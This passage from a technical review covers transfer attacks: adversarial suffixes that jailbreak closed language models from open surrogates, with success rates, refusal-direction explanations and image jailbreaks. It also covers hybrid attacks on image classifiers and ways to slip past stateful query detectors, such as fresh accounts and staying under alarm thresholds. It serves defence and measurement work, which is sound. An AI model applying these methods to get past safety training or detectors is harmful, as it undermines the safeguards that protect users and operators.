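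GPT-4 answered 8% of the requests with no attack. If it still answered all of those when the suffix was added, the suffix optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco got it to answer 22.9% of the requests it had refused.

The success test was lenient. Zou and colleagues say they required a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and used human judgement where necessary. According to Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, the test was a search for stock refusal phrases, which counts any reply without them as a success, even if the reply is useless.

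GPT-3.5 may also have been an unusually easy target. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so the attackers were working on something close to an imitation of their target. Such an attack still counts as zero-query. Zou and colleagues suggest imitating other closed models in the same way to see whether transfer to them improves.

Claude's low rates also have a partial explanation. Its chat interface, unlike its API, seemed to screen messages with a separate filter before they reached the model, and such a filter can stop even a first submission.

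As with images, optimising for longer did not always improve transfer. In one run, transfer to the closed models rose during the first half and then declined, while the loss on the open models levelled off.

### Thirteen open models

Operators of closed models can change their filters or retrain a model without telling anyone, which makes failures on those models hard to interpret. Meade and colleagues therefore studied transfer among 13 open models. They repeated the 2023 optimisation with three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, building three suffixes for each. They used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, to judge the replies, and subtracted each model's success rate without a suffix from its rate with one.

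The suffixes transferred to only some models. Those from two of the three combinations worked to some extent on MPT-7B-Chat, and those built only on Vicuna worked to some extent on Guanaco-7B. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, even though the suffixes were tested on the same 25 requests used to build them, which should have made success easier.

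For each combination and target, that zero rules out frequent transfer but not occasional transfer, because it comes from only 75 attempts, with three suffixes each tried on 25 requests. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 4% could produce no successes by chance. But each suffix was used in 25 of the attempts, so they weren't independent, and the true rate could be somewhat higher.

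The developers of all three resistant families had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Most of the models that were easier to attack had learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers.

Building suffixes directly on the preference-optimised models did not produce reliable transfer either. Suffixes built on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa. Three suffixes built on the 13B model raised the attack success rate even on that same model by an average of only four percentage points.

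The cleanest comparison is between Llama-2-7B-Chat and a copy that Meade and colleagues made by fine-tuning the base model, Llama-2-7B, on the chat model's answers. Without a suffix, the copy seemed almost as safe as the original. It gave harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of requests across five test sets, compared with none for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But when they optimised suffixes directly on each model, the attack succeeded on the copy within the first few steps, while the original was much slower and harder to attack. The copy had learned to refuse harmful requests without a suffix, but it was less robust to optimised suffixes than the original.

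Preference optimisation cannot be the whole explanation, however. OpenChat-3.5 resisted transfer without it, and GPT-3.5 was vulnerable even though Meade and colleagues class it as preference-optimised. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, using the old test for refusal phrases, but found little transfer to GPT-4. The model families also differ in their data and amount of safety training. Each search ran for at most 24 hours, so a more persistent attacker might do better, though Meade and colleagues think an average attacker would have less computing power than they did.

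### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of four small open models to explain why suffixes transfer. The researchers used GCG to build 10,000 suffixes per model, 100 for each of 100 harmful questions. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 questions, making 990,000 combinations per model. A larger language model judged the replies, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

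Their analysis relies on an earlier finding about refusal. As a model processes a message, it represents it internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Let a(q) be the activation at the end of request q. Averaging over many harmful and many harmless requests gives a refusal direction:

v = average a(harmful) − average a(harmless)

Adding v to the activation of a harmless request tends to produce a refusal, and subtracting it from that of a harmful request tends to prevent one. Ball and colleagues used v to define three quantities:

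- Refusal connectivity, a(q) · v, measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction before the attacker adds anything.
- Suffix push, a(q) · v − a(q + s) · v, measures how far the suffix s moves the activation away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of the change that is perpendicular to v.

They used a logistic regression to estimate how all three quantities together predict success, allowing for differences in how easy the requests were and how strong the suffixes were. The table gives the coefficients on a common scale, then the share of the variation explained by the three quantities and their interactions. A positive coefficient means that a higher value of the quantity is associated with more transfer. An asterisk marks results that chance could easily explain.

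| Tested on | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18* | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Qwen, with suffixes from Llama-3.2 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2, with suffixes from Qwen | −1.64* | −0.99* | 1.59* | 4% |

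Suffix push is the most consistent predictor. On Llama-2, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^3.61, or about 37, but the fitted probability for a typical request and suffix still rises only from about 0.06% to 2%. On Llama-3.2, the same increase in suffix push only about triples the odds.

Refusal connectivity matters most on Vicuna, which had the widest spread of values and answered some harmful questions without any suffix. On Qwen and Llama-2, its effect appears only when the regression includes the other quantities. This follows partly from the definitions, because for a given push, a request that starts further along the refusal direction also ends further along it.

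The evidence on orthogonal shift is weaker. When this shift was analysed alone, larger values were associated with more transfer on all four models, but in the joint analysis the effect was small and became negative on Vicuna and Llama-2. Suffixes that change the activation a lot probably tend to do so in several directions, which makes the separate effects hard to distinguish.

Similarity in meaning between two questions was a poor predictor of how well a suffix built for one would work on the other. The relationship was positive on every model, but it explained less than 5% of the variation.

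#### Transfer between two of the models

The only transfer between models in the study was between Llama-3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama-3.2, the harder model to attack, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama-3.2. Too few of Qwen's suffixes succeeded for the regression to find reliable predictors. An attacker might therefore do better with a surrogate that is hard to jailbreak, if the search finds a working suffix. But the suffixes that Meade and colleagues built on well-defended models did not transfer reliably, so the advantage may not hold for other pairs.

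#### Testing the explanation by intervention

These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also tried changing the quantities. First they had Vicuna rewrite each request in ten ways and measured whether versions less aligned with refusal were easier to jailbreak. They were, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama-3.2, which in a simple linear model would explain less than 1% and about 3% of the variation.

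They then changed the GCG loss on Llama-3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. With the best of six strengths for the new term, successes rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000 (1.4% to 2.1%). At the two highest strengths, the attack did worse than with the original loss. A similar term for orthogonal shift raised successes from 29 to 53 out of 2,000, but this test used only 100 suffixes, each on 20 requests, so two unusually good suffixes could have supplied all 24 extra successes.

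The interventions support the idea that moving the activation away from refusal helps a suffix transfer between requests. They don't show whether it also helps a suffix transfer to another model, because both changes to the loss were tested on Llama-3.2 itself. An outsider can't measure how far a suffix moves the activation inside a closed model, so an attacker using this effect would have to assume that the closed model's refusal direction responds as the surrogate's does.

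*SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) cites a different but compatible explanation from a 2025 study by Ben-Tov and colleagues. In that account, the strongest suffixes dominate the model's processing of the last few positions before the reply begins, whatever the request. This would explain why one suffix can work on many unrelated requests.

### Newer attacks and newer targets

Xu and colleagues published the clearest recent test in March 2026. They used three methods to build one suffix each on Vicuna-7B, then sent each suffix to four closed models. I-GCG is a 2025 refinement of GCG.

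| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| I-GCG | 30% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| TAO-Attack | 82% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

These figures are close to τ, since each comes from one suffix and one reply per request. The success test was also stricter than in 2023. A reply had to contain no stock refusal, then be classified as harmful by GPT-4 Turbo, and finally pass a human check.

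However, the test requests included the 25 used to build the suffix. All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test set of 50. If so, 82% is 41 successes, at most 25 of them on requests used to build the suffix. The suffix must then have worked on at least 16 of the 25 new requests, or 64%, so transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo was high even on those.

The low success rates are less precise. The new method succeeded 2 times out of 50 on Gemini 2 Flash, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. I-GCG scored the same on that model, so the result doesn't show that the new method beats the old ones there.

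Rajput and Subramanyam report much higher success rates, 99% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% on GPT-4o. They trained a small network on 1,686 suffixes that other researchers had built with GCG on three open models, Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. The network generates new suffixes almost instantly. For each request, they tried 100 of these and counted a success if any worked.

They also show how much this rule matters by varying the number of suffixes tried per request on Llama-2-13B-Chat. The last column below gives the rate that the independence formula, 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ, predicts for k suffixes from the single-suffix rate τ.

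| Suffixes tried (k) | Requests with at least one success | Prediction if tries are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

The formula fits surprisingly well, given that the 5% was estimated from only 100 requests. It failed badly for deepfake images because some of them resisted nearly every attack. Here most requests seem to succeed eventually, and each new suffix gives the attacker an almost independent chance. Extra tries therefore help this attacker a lot, so the operator gains a lot by blocking them. All 100 messages contain the same request, which gives a stateful defence plenty to compare.

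Rajput and Subramanyam do not report a success rate for a single suffix on GPT-4o. A 45% success rate after 100 tries would require a rate of 0.6% per try if all requests were equally vulnerable and the tries were independent. If instead 45% of requests succeeded on every try and the rest never did, the single-suffix rate would be 45%. The pattern on Llama-2-13B-Chat suggests a rate near the lower end of this range, but that model may be a poor guide to GPT-4o.

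Counting a request as a success if any of 100 tries works also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If an automated judge randomly marked one harmless reply in 200 as harmful, 39% of requests would appear to succeed even with no real jailbreaks. But a rival generator in its standard form scored only 1% on GPT-4o, also with 100 tries per request, so random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the 45%.

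The same rival reached 22% once its training suffixes also came from Vicuna and Guanaco, so the choice of surrogate matters here as well.

### Jailbreaks hidden in images

Many chatbots also accept images, which might seem to offer attackers an easier route because pixels can be changed gradually, avoiding the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens. Zou and colleagues found it fairly trivial to jailbreak a model by adjusting embeddings continuously. Public text interfaces do not accept embeddings, but an attacker can submit an image as a continuous input instead.

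Yet optimised image jailbreaks have transferred poorly. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images on more than 40 open models. The images reliably jailbroke the models they were optimised on, including several at once, but had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Partial transfer occurred between models with nearly identical training and between different stages of one model's training. Transfer also improved when the images were optimised on a larger group of models that closely resembled the target.

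Images that make commercial models misdescribe a picture transfer far better than jailbreak images, but they only have to imitate another picture's encoding. A jailbreak image also has to affect how the language model responds to a harmful request.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose a more general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks transfer when they work through the input that models share, such as text or pixels. Attacks that exploit one model's internal representations fail to transfer, they say, unless the other model's representations are arranged similarly. On this view, every model reads a suffix as text, but a jailbreak image reaches the language model through internal representations that differ from model to model. The images' failure to transfer would then be due to how researchers built them, and a different kind of image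 attack could still transfer.

### The transfer rate for suffixes

For a single suffix sent without first querying the target, the best estimates of the success rate range from 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to between 4% and 8% on GPT-4 Turbo and the two Gemini models. These rates come from the same suffix and the same success test, so the difference is due to the targets. A query counter would do little to protect a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, since at least four fifths of these attacks could succeed on the first message. For the other three models, a counter that stopped further attempts could hold the success rate to a few per cent if it recognised the attempts as related.

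The test for success also affects the measured rate, though less than the target or the number of tries does. Rajput and Subramanyam scored three attacks on Llama-2-13B-Chat with two automated judges each. Changing the judge moved the rates from 28% to 65%, from 24% to 35% and from 85% to 97%. They also asked four researchers to rate replies that a judge had already accepted. Replies from the rival generator averaged 3.6 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 4.6 for replies from their own generator, so some of the apparent successes only loosely addressed the request. A lenient test can therefore double a rate, but it cannot explain the gap between the 4% on Gemini 2 Flash and the 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

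None of the five suffix studies tested a Claude model newer than Claude 2, an OpenAI model newer than GPT-4o or a Gemini model newer than Gemini 2 Flash, so they provide no value of τ for the closed models that companies were offering in October 2026. Researchers working on misdescribed images, by contrast, had tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 by August 2026.

The rate may not have kept falling. Xu and colleagues built all their transferred suffixes on Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, and part of the drop on newer targets may reflect their growing difference from that surrogate. A better method also raised the rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 30% to 82% with the same surrogate. An operator would have to measure τ for a current model using suffixes from several recent open models and requests not used in the search, with one suffix and one reply per request.

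## Attacks that transfer first and query afterwards

If an attacker's first submission fails but the service still accepts queries, its answers can help the attacker improve the input. A hybrid attack like this, which combines a surrogate with answers from the target, often needs far fewer queries than an attack without a surrogate. A query limit that looks strict against ordinary query-based attacks may therefore be too loose against hybrid ones.

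Attackers can use surrogates in four ways:

- As a starting point: if an image built on the surrogate fails, the attacker begins a query-based attack from that image instead of from the original photograph.
- As a guide to the gradient: the attacker still estimates the target's gradient from queries, but chooses probes that lean towards the surrogate's gradient.
- As a small set of weights to search over: the attacker holds several surrogates and uses the target's answers to decide how much each one should count when building the next image.
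- As a model to refit: the attacker retrains the surrogate on the target's answers and then builds new images on it.

### Starting from the failed image

In 2019, Suya and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools the surrogates but not the target is probably still closer to fooling the target than the original photograph is, so a query-based attack that starts from that image should need fewer queries. This starting point doesn't allow a larger perturbation, because the final image must still lie within ε of the original photograph.

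They tested this with AutoZOOM and NES, both of which estimate gradients from the target's scores. The attacks were again targeted for ordinary models and untargeted for robust ones. The test sets were 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), with a limit of 4,000 queries per image, and 100 images from ImageNet. The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries for ImageNet, but the average query counts are higher than that, so the real limit must have been too.

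The table shows the average number of queries per success, which is the total number of queries, including those spent on images where the attack never succeeded, divided by the number of successes. A cold start is the same query-based attack run from the original photograph. The two hybrid figures for robust surrogates are calculated from the percentage savings in the paper.

| Target | Surrogates | Query attack | τ | Cold start | Hybrid | Saving |
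|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | Ordinary | AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 | 82.5% |
| MNIST, ordinary | Ordinary | NES | 62.8% | 3,284 | 1,000 | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Ordinary | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Ordinary | NES | 63.6% | 1,091 | 340 | 68.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | Ordinary | AutoZOOM | 3.4% | 44,354 | 30,089 | 32.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | Ordinary | NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 | 23.2% |
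| CIFAR-10, robust | Ordinary | AutoZOOM | 10.1% | 2,632 | 2,532 | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | Ordinary | NES | 10.1% | 7,371 | 7,317 | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | Robust | AutoZOOM | 40.7% | 2,632 | about 2,090 | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | Robust | NES | 40.7% | 7,371 | about 5,000 | 32.1% |

On the ordinary CIFAR-10 target, AutoZOOM's average number of queries per input fell from 1,117 to 271, and its success rate rose from 92.9% to 98.2%. The query averages include failed attacks.

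The figure of 271 has two parts. The 63.6% of images that transferred cost one query each, and a further 34.6% succeeded after more queries, at an average of 781 per success:

0.636 × 1 + 0.346 × 781 ≈ 271

The 781 already includes the queries used on the 1.8% of images on which the attack never succeeded. The average over all the images that didn't transfer is about 743 queries per image.

Images that don't transfer are also harder to attack from scratch. On these images, a cold start took 2,143 queries per success, compared with 1,203 over the whole set. The better starting point cut the 2,143 to 781. Images that transferred outright accounted for between 40% and 58% of the overall saving, depending on how many cold-start failures were among the harder images. Better starting points accounted for the rest.

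On ImageNet, where only 3.4% of images transferred, about nine tenths of the reduction in queries with NES came from better starting points. A surrogate can therefore be useful even when its images rarely succeed on the first submission.

Against the robust target, ordinary surrogates saved almost no queries. With AutoZOOM, they gave a worse starting point than the original photograph for 27% of images, compared with 1.4% against the ordinary target. Robust surrogates reduced the 27% to 4.5%, which fits the finding that attacks transfer better when the surrogate and target are trained similarly.

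Even then, AutoZOOM saved only about a fifth of its queries, although 40.7% of images transferred, mainly because the attack never succeeded on 31.3% of images. If it used all 4,000 queries on each of these, failures account for about 87% of all queries sent. An attacker would save many more queries by giving up earlier on such images than by using a better surrogate.

### The surrogate's gradient as a guide

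Suya and colleagues also considered using the surrogate's gradient during the query phase. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the surrogates' gradients were almost perpendicular to the target's, as earlier researchers had reported for ImageNet. They concluded that simply combining the two gradients would not work, but left open whether a more sophisticated method might.

The same year, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, reported large savings from this kind of guidance. Their attack probes the target in directions

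u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w

where v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length one and w is a random direction perpendicular to it. The number λ sets how much the attacker trusts the surrogate. At λ = 1 the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient without estimating anything.

The best λ depends on the cosine α between the two gradients, which the attacker can estimate with few queries. One query a short distance along v gives the target's slope in that direction. Ten queries in random directions give a rough estimate of the length of the target's gradient, and dividing the slope by this length gives α. If α is negative, the attacker reverses v.

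With q queries per gradient estimate and D dimensions, Cheng and colleagues prove that under their measure of error the attacker should rely entirely on the surrogate when

α² ≥ (2q − 1) / (D + 2q − 2)

The right-hand side is tiny when D is large. The table applies their results to 50 queries per estimate.

| Typical or required cosine with the target's gradient | CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072) | ImageNet (D ≈ 270,000) |
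|---|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Gradient estimated from 50 random probes | 0.13 | 0.014 |
| Surrogate's gradient best used alone | 0.18 or more | 0.019 or more |

This largely resolves the apparent contradiction. A cosine of 0.02 is close to zero, and on CIFAR-10 it is hardly better than chance. On ImageNet, the same cosine makes the surrogate's gradient a better guide than 50 random queries, because each random query provides so little information in 270,000 dimensions.

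Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images, using one surrogate and counting any wrong label as a success. Average queries per successful image fell from 1,309 to 745 on one target, from 749 to 331 on another and from 673 to 265 on a third. Success rates stayed at about 98% or higher. The choice of λ mattered, and with a fixed value of 0.05 the first target's average fell only to 1,021. The surrogate's gradient was most useful early in an attack and became less useful as the image changed.

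The goal of the attack probably also explains some of the disagreement. Suya and colleagues needed a specific wrong label on their ordinary targets, and they point out that the savings from gradient guidance were for untargeted attacks. A later comparison in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) supports their caution. With up to 500 queries per image, the guided attack succeeded on about 93% of images when any wrong label counted, but on almost none when a specific wrong label was required.

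The 2023 survey by Suya and colleagues suggests that surrogates can save more queries by providing a good starting point than by guiding the search. In its comparison of attacks with the same four surrogates, submitting a transferred image first and running the Square Attack only on the failures took about a tenth as many queries as using the surrogates to choose probes. The two attacks also search differently, so how they use the surrogates may not explain the whole gap.

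### Searching over weights

Both of these methods still search a space with thousands of dimensions. Cai and colleagues reduced it to 20, one for each of their surrogates. They give surrogate i a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and build the image that minimises

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₂₀L₂₀

where Lᵢ measures how far surrogate i is from giving the label the attacker wants. Different weights produce different images, and all of this work happens offline.

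The attacker first weights all the surrogates equally and submits the resulting image, so the first query is an ordinary transfer attack. If that fails, the attacker picks one surrogate, builds one image with its weight slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered, and submits both. The attacker keeps the weights behind whichever image brings the target's scores closer to the goal, then repeats this with the next surrogate, for up to 50 queries in total.

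The attack was tested on 1,000 images similar to those in ImageNet, with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 16/255 and a chosen wrong label as the target for each image.

| Target | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9% | 3.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4% | 1.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7% | 1.8 |

The strongest rival attacks could use up to 500 queries per image and averaged between 70 and 101, with success rates of 85% to 95%. When any wrong label counted as a success, the new attack succeeded on at least 99.8% of images with an average of 1.2 queries.

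The averages in the table must have left out failures. On VGG-19, 4.1% of images failed after 50 queries each, which would add about two queries to an average over all images. With failures included, the average was closer to five queries per image, which is still very low.

In a smaller test on VGG-19, the attack succeeded on 54% of images at the first query and on 96% within 50. A perfect one-query counter would therefore have stopped the attack on about 42% of images. The images that didn't transfer needed roughly ten queries each, compared with 743 for AutoZOOM on CIFAR-10.

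The attack owes some of this success to favourable surrogates. The 20 surrogates included close relatives of all three targets, such as VGG-16 for VGG-19, and all were trained on the same public image collection. Success rates were much lower with only four surrogates. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a diverse pool, which an attacker may not find for tasks other than image classification. The method also replaces queries with offline computation, taking 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card to build one image with 20 surrogates.

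Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with an unknown design and its own set of labels, was a harder test. On 100 images, Cai and colleagues changed its top label 91% of the time, with an average of 2.9 queries and a smaller perturbation limit of 12/255. A rival attack had needed 8 queries in a similar experiment. However, the goal was easy because the service usually returned about ten labels per image, and swapping the top one for another accurate label would count as success. The result dates from 2022, and the service may have changed since.

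The search needs scores, so when a service returns only labels, the attacker can run the search against a stand-in target of their own. They save every image it produces and submit them to the real service in the same order until one works, which amounts to repeated zero-query attempts. With VGG-19 as the stand-in, this method fooled five of six other models on nearly every image. On the sixth, a large vision transformer with a different design from most of the surrogates, success rose from 18% at the first query to 63%.

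### Refitting the surrogate to the target's answers

A query-based attack produces many images, each labelled or scored by the target. Suya and colleagues added these to the surrogates' training data and periodically retrained the surrogates, hoping that later images would transfer more often. The table shows the effect on ordinary targets when they combined this retraining with the better starting points.

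| Data and query attack | τ before refitting | τ after | Queries per success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 60.6% | 74.7% | 282 | 194 |
| MNIST, NES | 60.6% | 76.9% | 1,000 | 671 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 65.6% | 19.7% | 276 | 459 |
| CIFAR-10, NES | 65.6% | 40.7% | 340 | 427 |

Refitting the surrogates helped on handwritten digits but hurt badly on photographs. Suya and colleagues have no clear explanation, but they suspect that hundreds of near-copies of a few images make poor training data for a complicated task. They suggest mixing in more natural images or leaving some surrogates unchanged.

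Varied queries might therefore work better, and they would also look more like ordinary traffic. But copying a whole model can take many queries. The 2023 survey cites a method that needs at least four million to copy a CIFAR-10 model. An attacker has to make the copy only once and can then use it to attack any number of images.

### When it pays to transfer first

Let c₀ be the average number of queries per input for a cold start, and c_w the average for an input that didn't transfer, including its failed first submission. The hybrid attack is cheaper when

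τ + (1 − τ)c_w < c₀

On CIFAR-10 with AutoZOOM, τ is 0.636, c_w is about 743 and c₀ is 1,117, so the left-hand side is about 271. The hybrid attack would still have needed fewer queries than the query-only attack if c_w had been 3,000. If the two attacks have different success rates, the comparison should use queries per success, which is each side divided by that attack's success rate.

An attacker who distrusts the new starting point can return to the original photograph after a failure. The transfer attempt has then wasted a single query. Let c_e be the average cold-start cost of the inputs that would have transferred. Trying the transfer first saves queries on average if

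τ · c_e > 1

At a transfer rate of 3.4%, trying one transferred example first saves queries overall if the inputs on which it succeeds would otherwise have needed more than about 29 queries each. At 0.2%, the threshold rises to 500. Targeted attacks on ImageNet that started from scratch took tens of thousands of queries on average, so even a poor surrogate is probably worth one try.

#### Different query budgets

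With a budget of one query, the hybrid attack is just a transfer attack and succeeds at rate τ.

When an attacker can make only a few queries, the average number needed can mislead, because the share of attacks that finish within the limit matters more. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used a perturbation built on CLIP as the starting point for a label-only attack on an ImageNet classifier. The average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350, but half of the images needed no more than 12, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700. A cap of 12 queries would still let half of these attacks through, though an operator who looked only at the average might think a cap of 1,000 would stop most of them.

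The number of queries the 2019 attacks needed also varied greatly between images. Among the CIFAR-10 images that didn't transfer, the tenth that needed the fewest queries took an average of 51 with NES, compared with 933 across all of them. On ImageNet the corresponding tenth averaged 1,522. A better starting point would therefore add a few percentage points to the success rate on CIFAR-10 within about 50 queries, but probably almost nothing on ImageNet. Searching over weights works much better with so few queries, if the attacker has enough good surrogates.

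With hundreds or thousands of queries, many attacks on ordinary models succeed with or without a surrogate, so the main benefit of a surrogate is a lower cost. NES succeeded on every ImageNet image both with and without one. At Google's 2019 price, a surrogate would have reduced the cost of each success from about $28 to $22. For AutoZOOM on CIFAR-10, it would have reduced the cost from $1.80 to $0.41.

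#### Choosing which images to attack

An attacker who doesn't mind which images succeed should submit every candidate once before querying any failed image again. With a transfer success rate of τ, transfer attempts alone take an average of 1/τ queries per success. On ImageNet that is about 29 queries, compared with 14,430 if the attacker follows up every failure with NES.

The attacker can also rank the candidates offline. Suya and colleagues started with the images that had fooled the most surrogates in the fewest steps. On the robust CIFAR-10 target with ordinary surrogates, the first ten successes took 20.4 queries on average, compared with 100.8 in random order, so the transfer rate among the submitted images was about 49% instead of 10%. With robust surrogates, the first ten successes took 11.8 queries on average, a rate of about 85%. The ranking uses no answers from the target, so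 these are still zero-query attacks. A low average τ may therefore falsely reassure an operator.

The ranking doesn't always help. On ImageNet, the saving came from trying every transfer first. The first success took 28 queries, which the paper contrasts with more than 15,000 for an attacker who finishes each image before starting the next. But about three of the 100 images transferred, so submitting each image once in random order should find the first success after about 25 queries.

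Once no more images succeed by transfer alone, the attacker can use the scores from the failed submissions to see which images came closest. On the robust target with ordinary surrogates, Suya and colleagues used these scores to find ten more successes with an average of 1,248 queries. They needed 3,465 when they used only the offline ranking and 26,336 when they attacked images in random order. A service that returns only labels would not give the attacker these scores.

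#### When one failure ends the attack

If the operator blocks the attacker after one failed attempt, c_w is effectively infinite and the hybrid attack has no advantage. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks come with no guarantee.

Choosing the image carefully matters most here. In the tests on the robust CIFAR-10 target, the top-ranked image built on ordinary surrogates appears to have worked on the first try in three of five runs, and the one built on robust surrogates worked in all five. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 49% makes an attempt worthwhile even when the loss from failure is almost as large as the gain from success, rather than only when it is less than about a ninth of the gain. But an attacker who must impersonate a particular person, or get a particular file past a filter, has far fewer inputs to choose from.

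#### Language models

All the hybrid results above come from image classifiers. The inequality also applies to jailbreak suffixes, but a refusal probably gives the attacker much less information than a list of scores, so c_w could be high. Sending another suffix is also a strong alternative. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the suffixes that Rajput and Subramanyam generated worked about 5% of the time, and repeated tries were almost independent, so an attacker would need about 20 messages per success without using the model's answers. A hybrid attack on that model would have to need fewer messages than this to be worthwhile.

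### Hybrid attacks on a stateful defence

If alarms matter more to the attacker than queries, the same comparison can be made by counting alarms. A new account's first submission cannot trigger the 2019 detector, so a transferred image submitted this way raises no alarm. At the detector's highest possible rate of one alarm per 51 queries, the CIFAR-10 attack with AutoZOOM would trigger at most about 22 alarms per image from a cold start and about 5 as a hybrid.

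Chen and colleagues tested their detector against a different hybrid, which fits a new surrogate for each image. The attacker makes many copies of the image with heavy random noise and queries the target for their labels. These copies differ enough from one another that they should rarely trigger an alarm. The attacker also makes copies with very little noise and assumes, without querying the target, that they keep the original label. The attacker then trains a small network on both sets, uses it to build an adversarial example and submits that example to the target.

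The untargeted attack succeeded on 14% of images, using 8,192 queries and triggering 82 alarms per attempt. The targeted version failed because too few of the noisy images received the target label. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker the best amount of noise for avoiding the detector, which a real attacker would not know.

They note that this attack triggered between a third and an eighth as many alarms as most of the others they tried. But the comparison ignores how often the attack fails. If failed attempts trigger as many alarms as successful ones, an attacker would trigger about 586 alarms (82 / 0.14) and make more than 58,000 queries for each success. The unmodified Boundary Attack always succeeded, triggered 288 alarms on average, and made the classifier output a label the attacker had chosen. The surrogate attack succeeded only 5% of the time against a version of the classifier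 trained to resist transferred images.

Fitting a surrogate to noisy copies of one image may appeal to an attacker who has no suitable training data, but an attacker who has it would have no reason to use this method, because images built on a surrogate trained with the target's own data transferred far more often. Chen and colleagues suggest that more carefully chosen queries might improve the method.

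The attack that searches over weights would be a much more serious threat to this detector. It stops after 50 queries, and the detector cannot raise its first alarm until the 51st. If the service returned scores and its classifier were as easy to fool as VGG-19, an attacker who used a new account for each image could succeed on about 96% of them without triggering an alarm.

Faster detectors might do better. AdvQDet detects an ordinary query-based attack in about three queries. At that rate, this attack could send only its first image and one pair of variations. The variations probably resemble one another closely, since each new image starts from the previous perturbation and uses only slightly different weights. But Cai and colleagues measured their query counts on ordinary classifiers and Google's service, not against a stateful defence, so their figures can't show how many of these images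 a fast detector would link, or how much less often the attack would succeed if it had to make its images less alike.

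## Defences that lower the transfer rate

A query counter can't reduce the success rate of a first submission much below the transfer rate τ. To go lower, an operator has to change which inputs fool the target, check or clean each input individually, or make the surrogates available to attackers less useful. Researchers have tried all three on images and the last two on language models.

### Training on other models' adversarial examples

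The standard way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the model as it trains and teaches it to label the results correctly. If the attack is a quick one-step method, the model can learn to make that attack produce weak perturbations instead of learning to resist strong ones. Ensemble adversarial training avoids this by building the adversarial examples on other models, whose weights stay fixed. It also trains the classifier on the kind of image a transfer attacker would send.

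Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way to accompany their 2019 detector. They then attacked it with images built on a surrogate that had not been used in the training. FGSM is a one-step attack, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is a slower method that optimises the perturbation.

| Share of images misclassified | Ordinary classifier | After ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
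| No attack | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| FGSM, any wrong label | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, any wrong label | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, chosen wrong label | 18.8% | 1.0% |

The remaining untargeted success rate is close to the classifier's error rate on unaltered photographs. If the attack rates include images the classifier already got wrong, and those stay wrong, the Carlini-Wagner attack adds errors on only (16.4 − 14.6)/85.4, or 2.1%, of the images the classifier would otherwise have got right.

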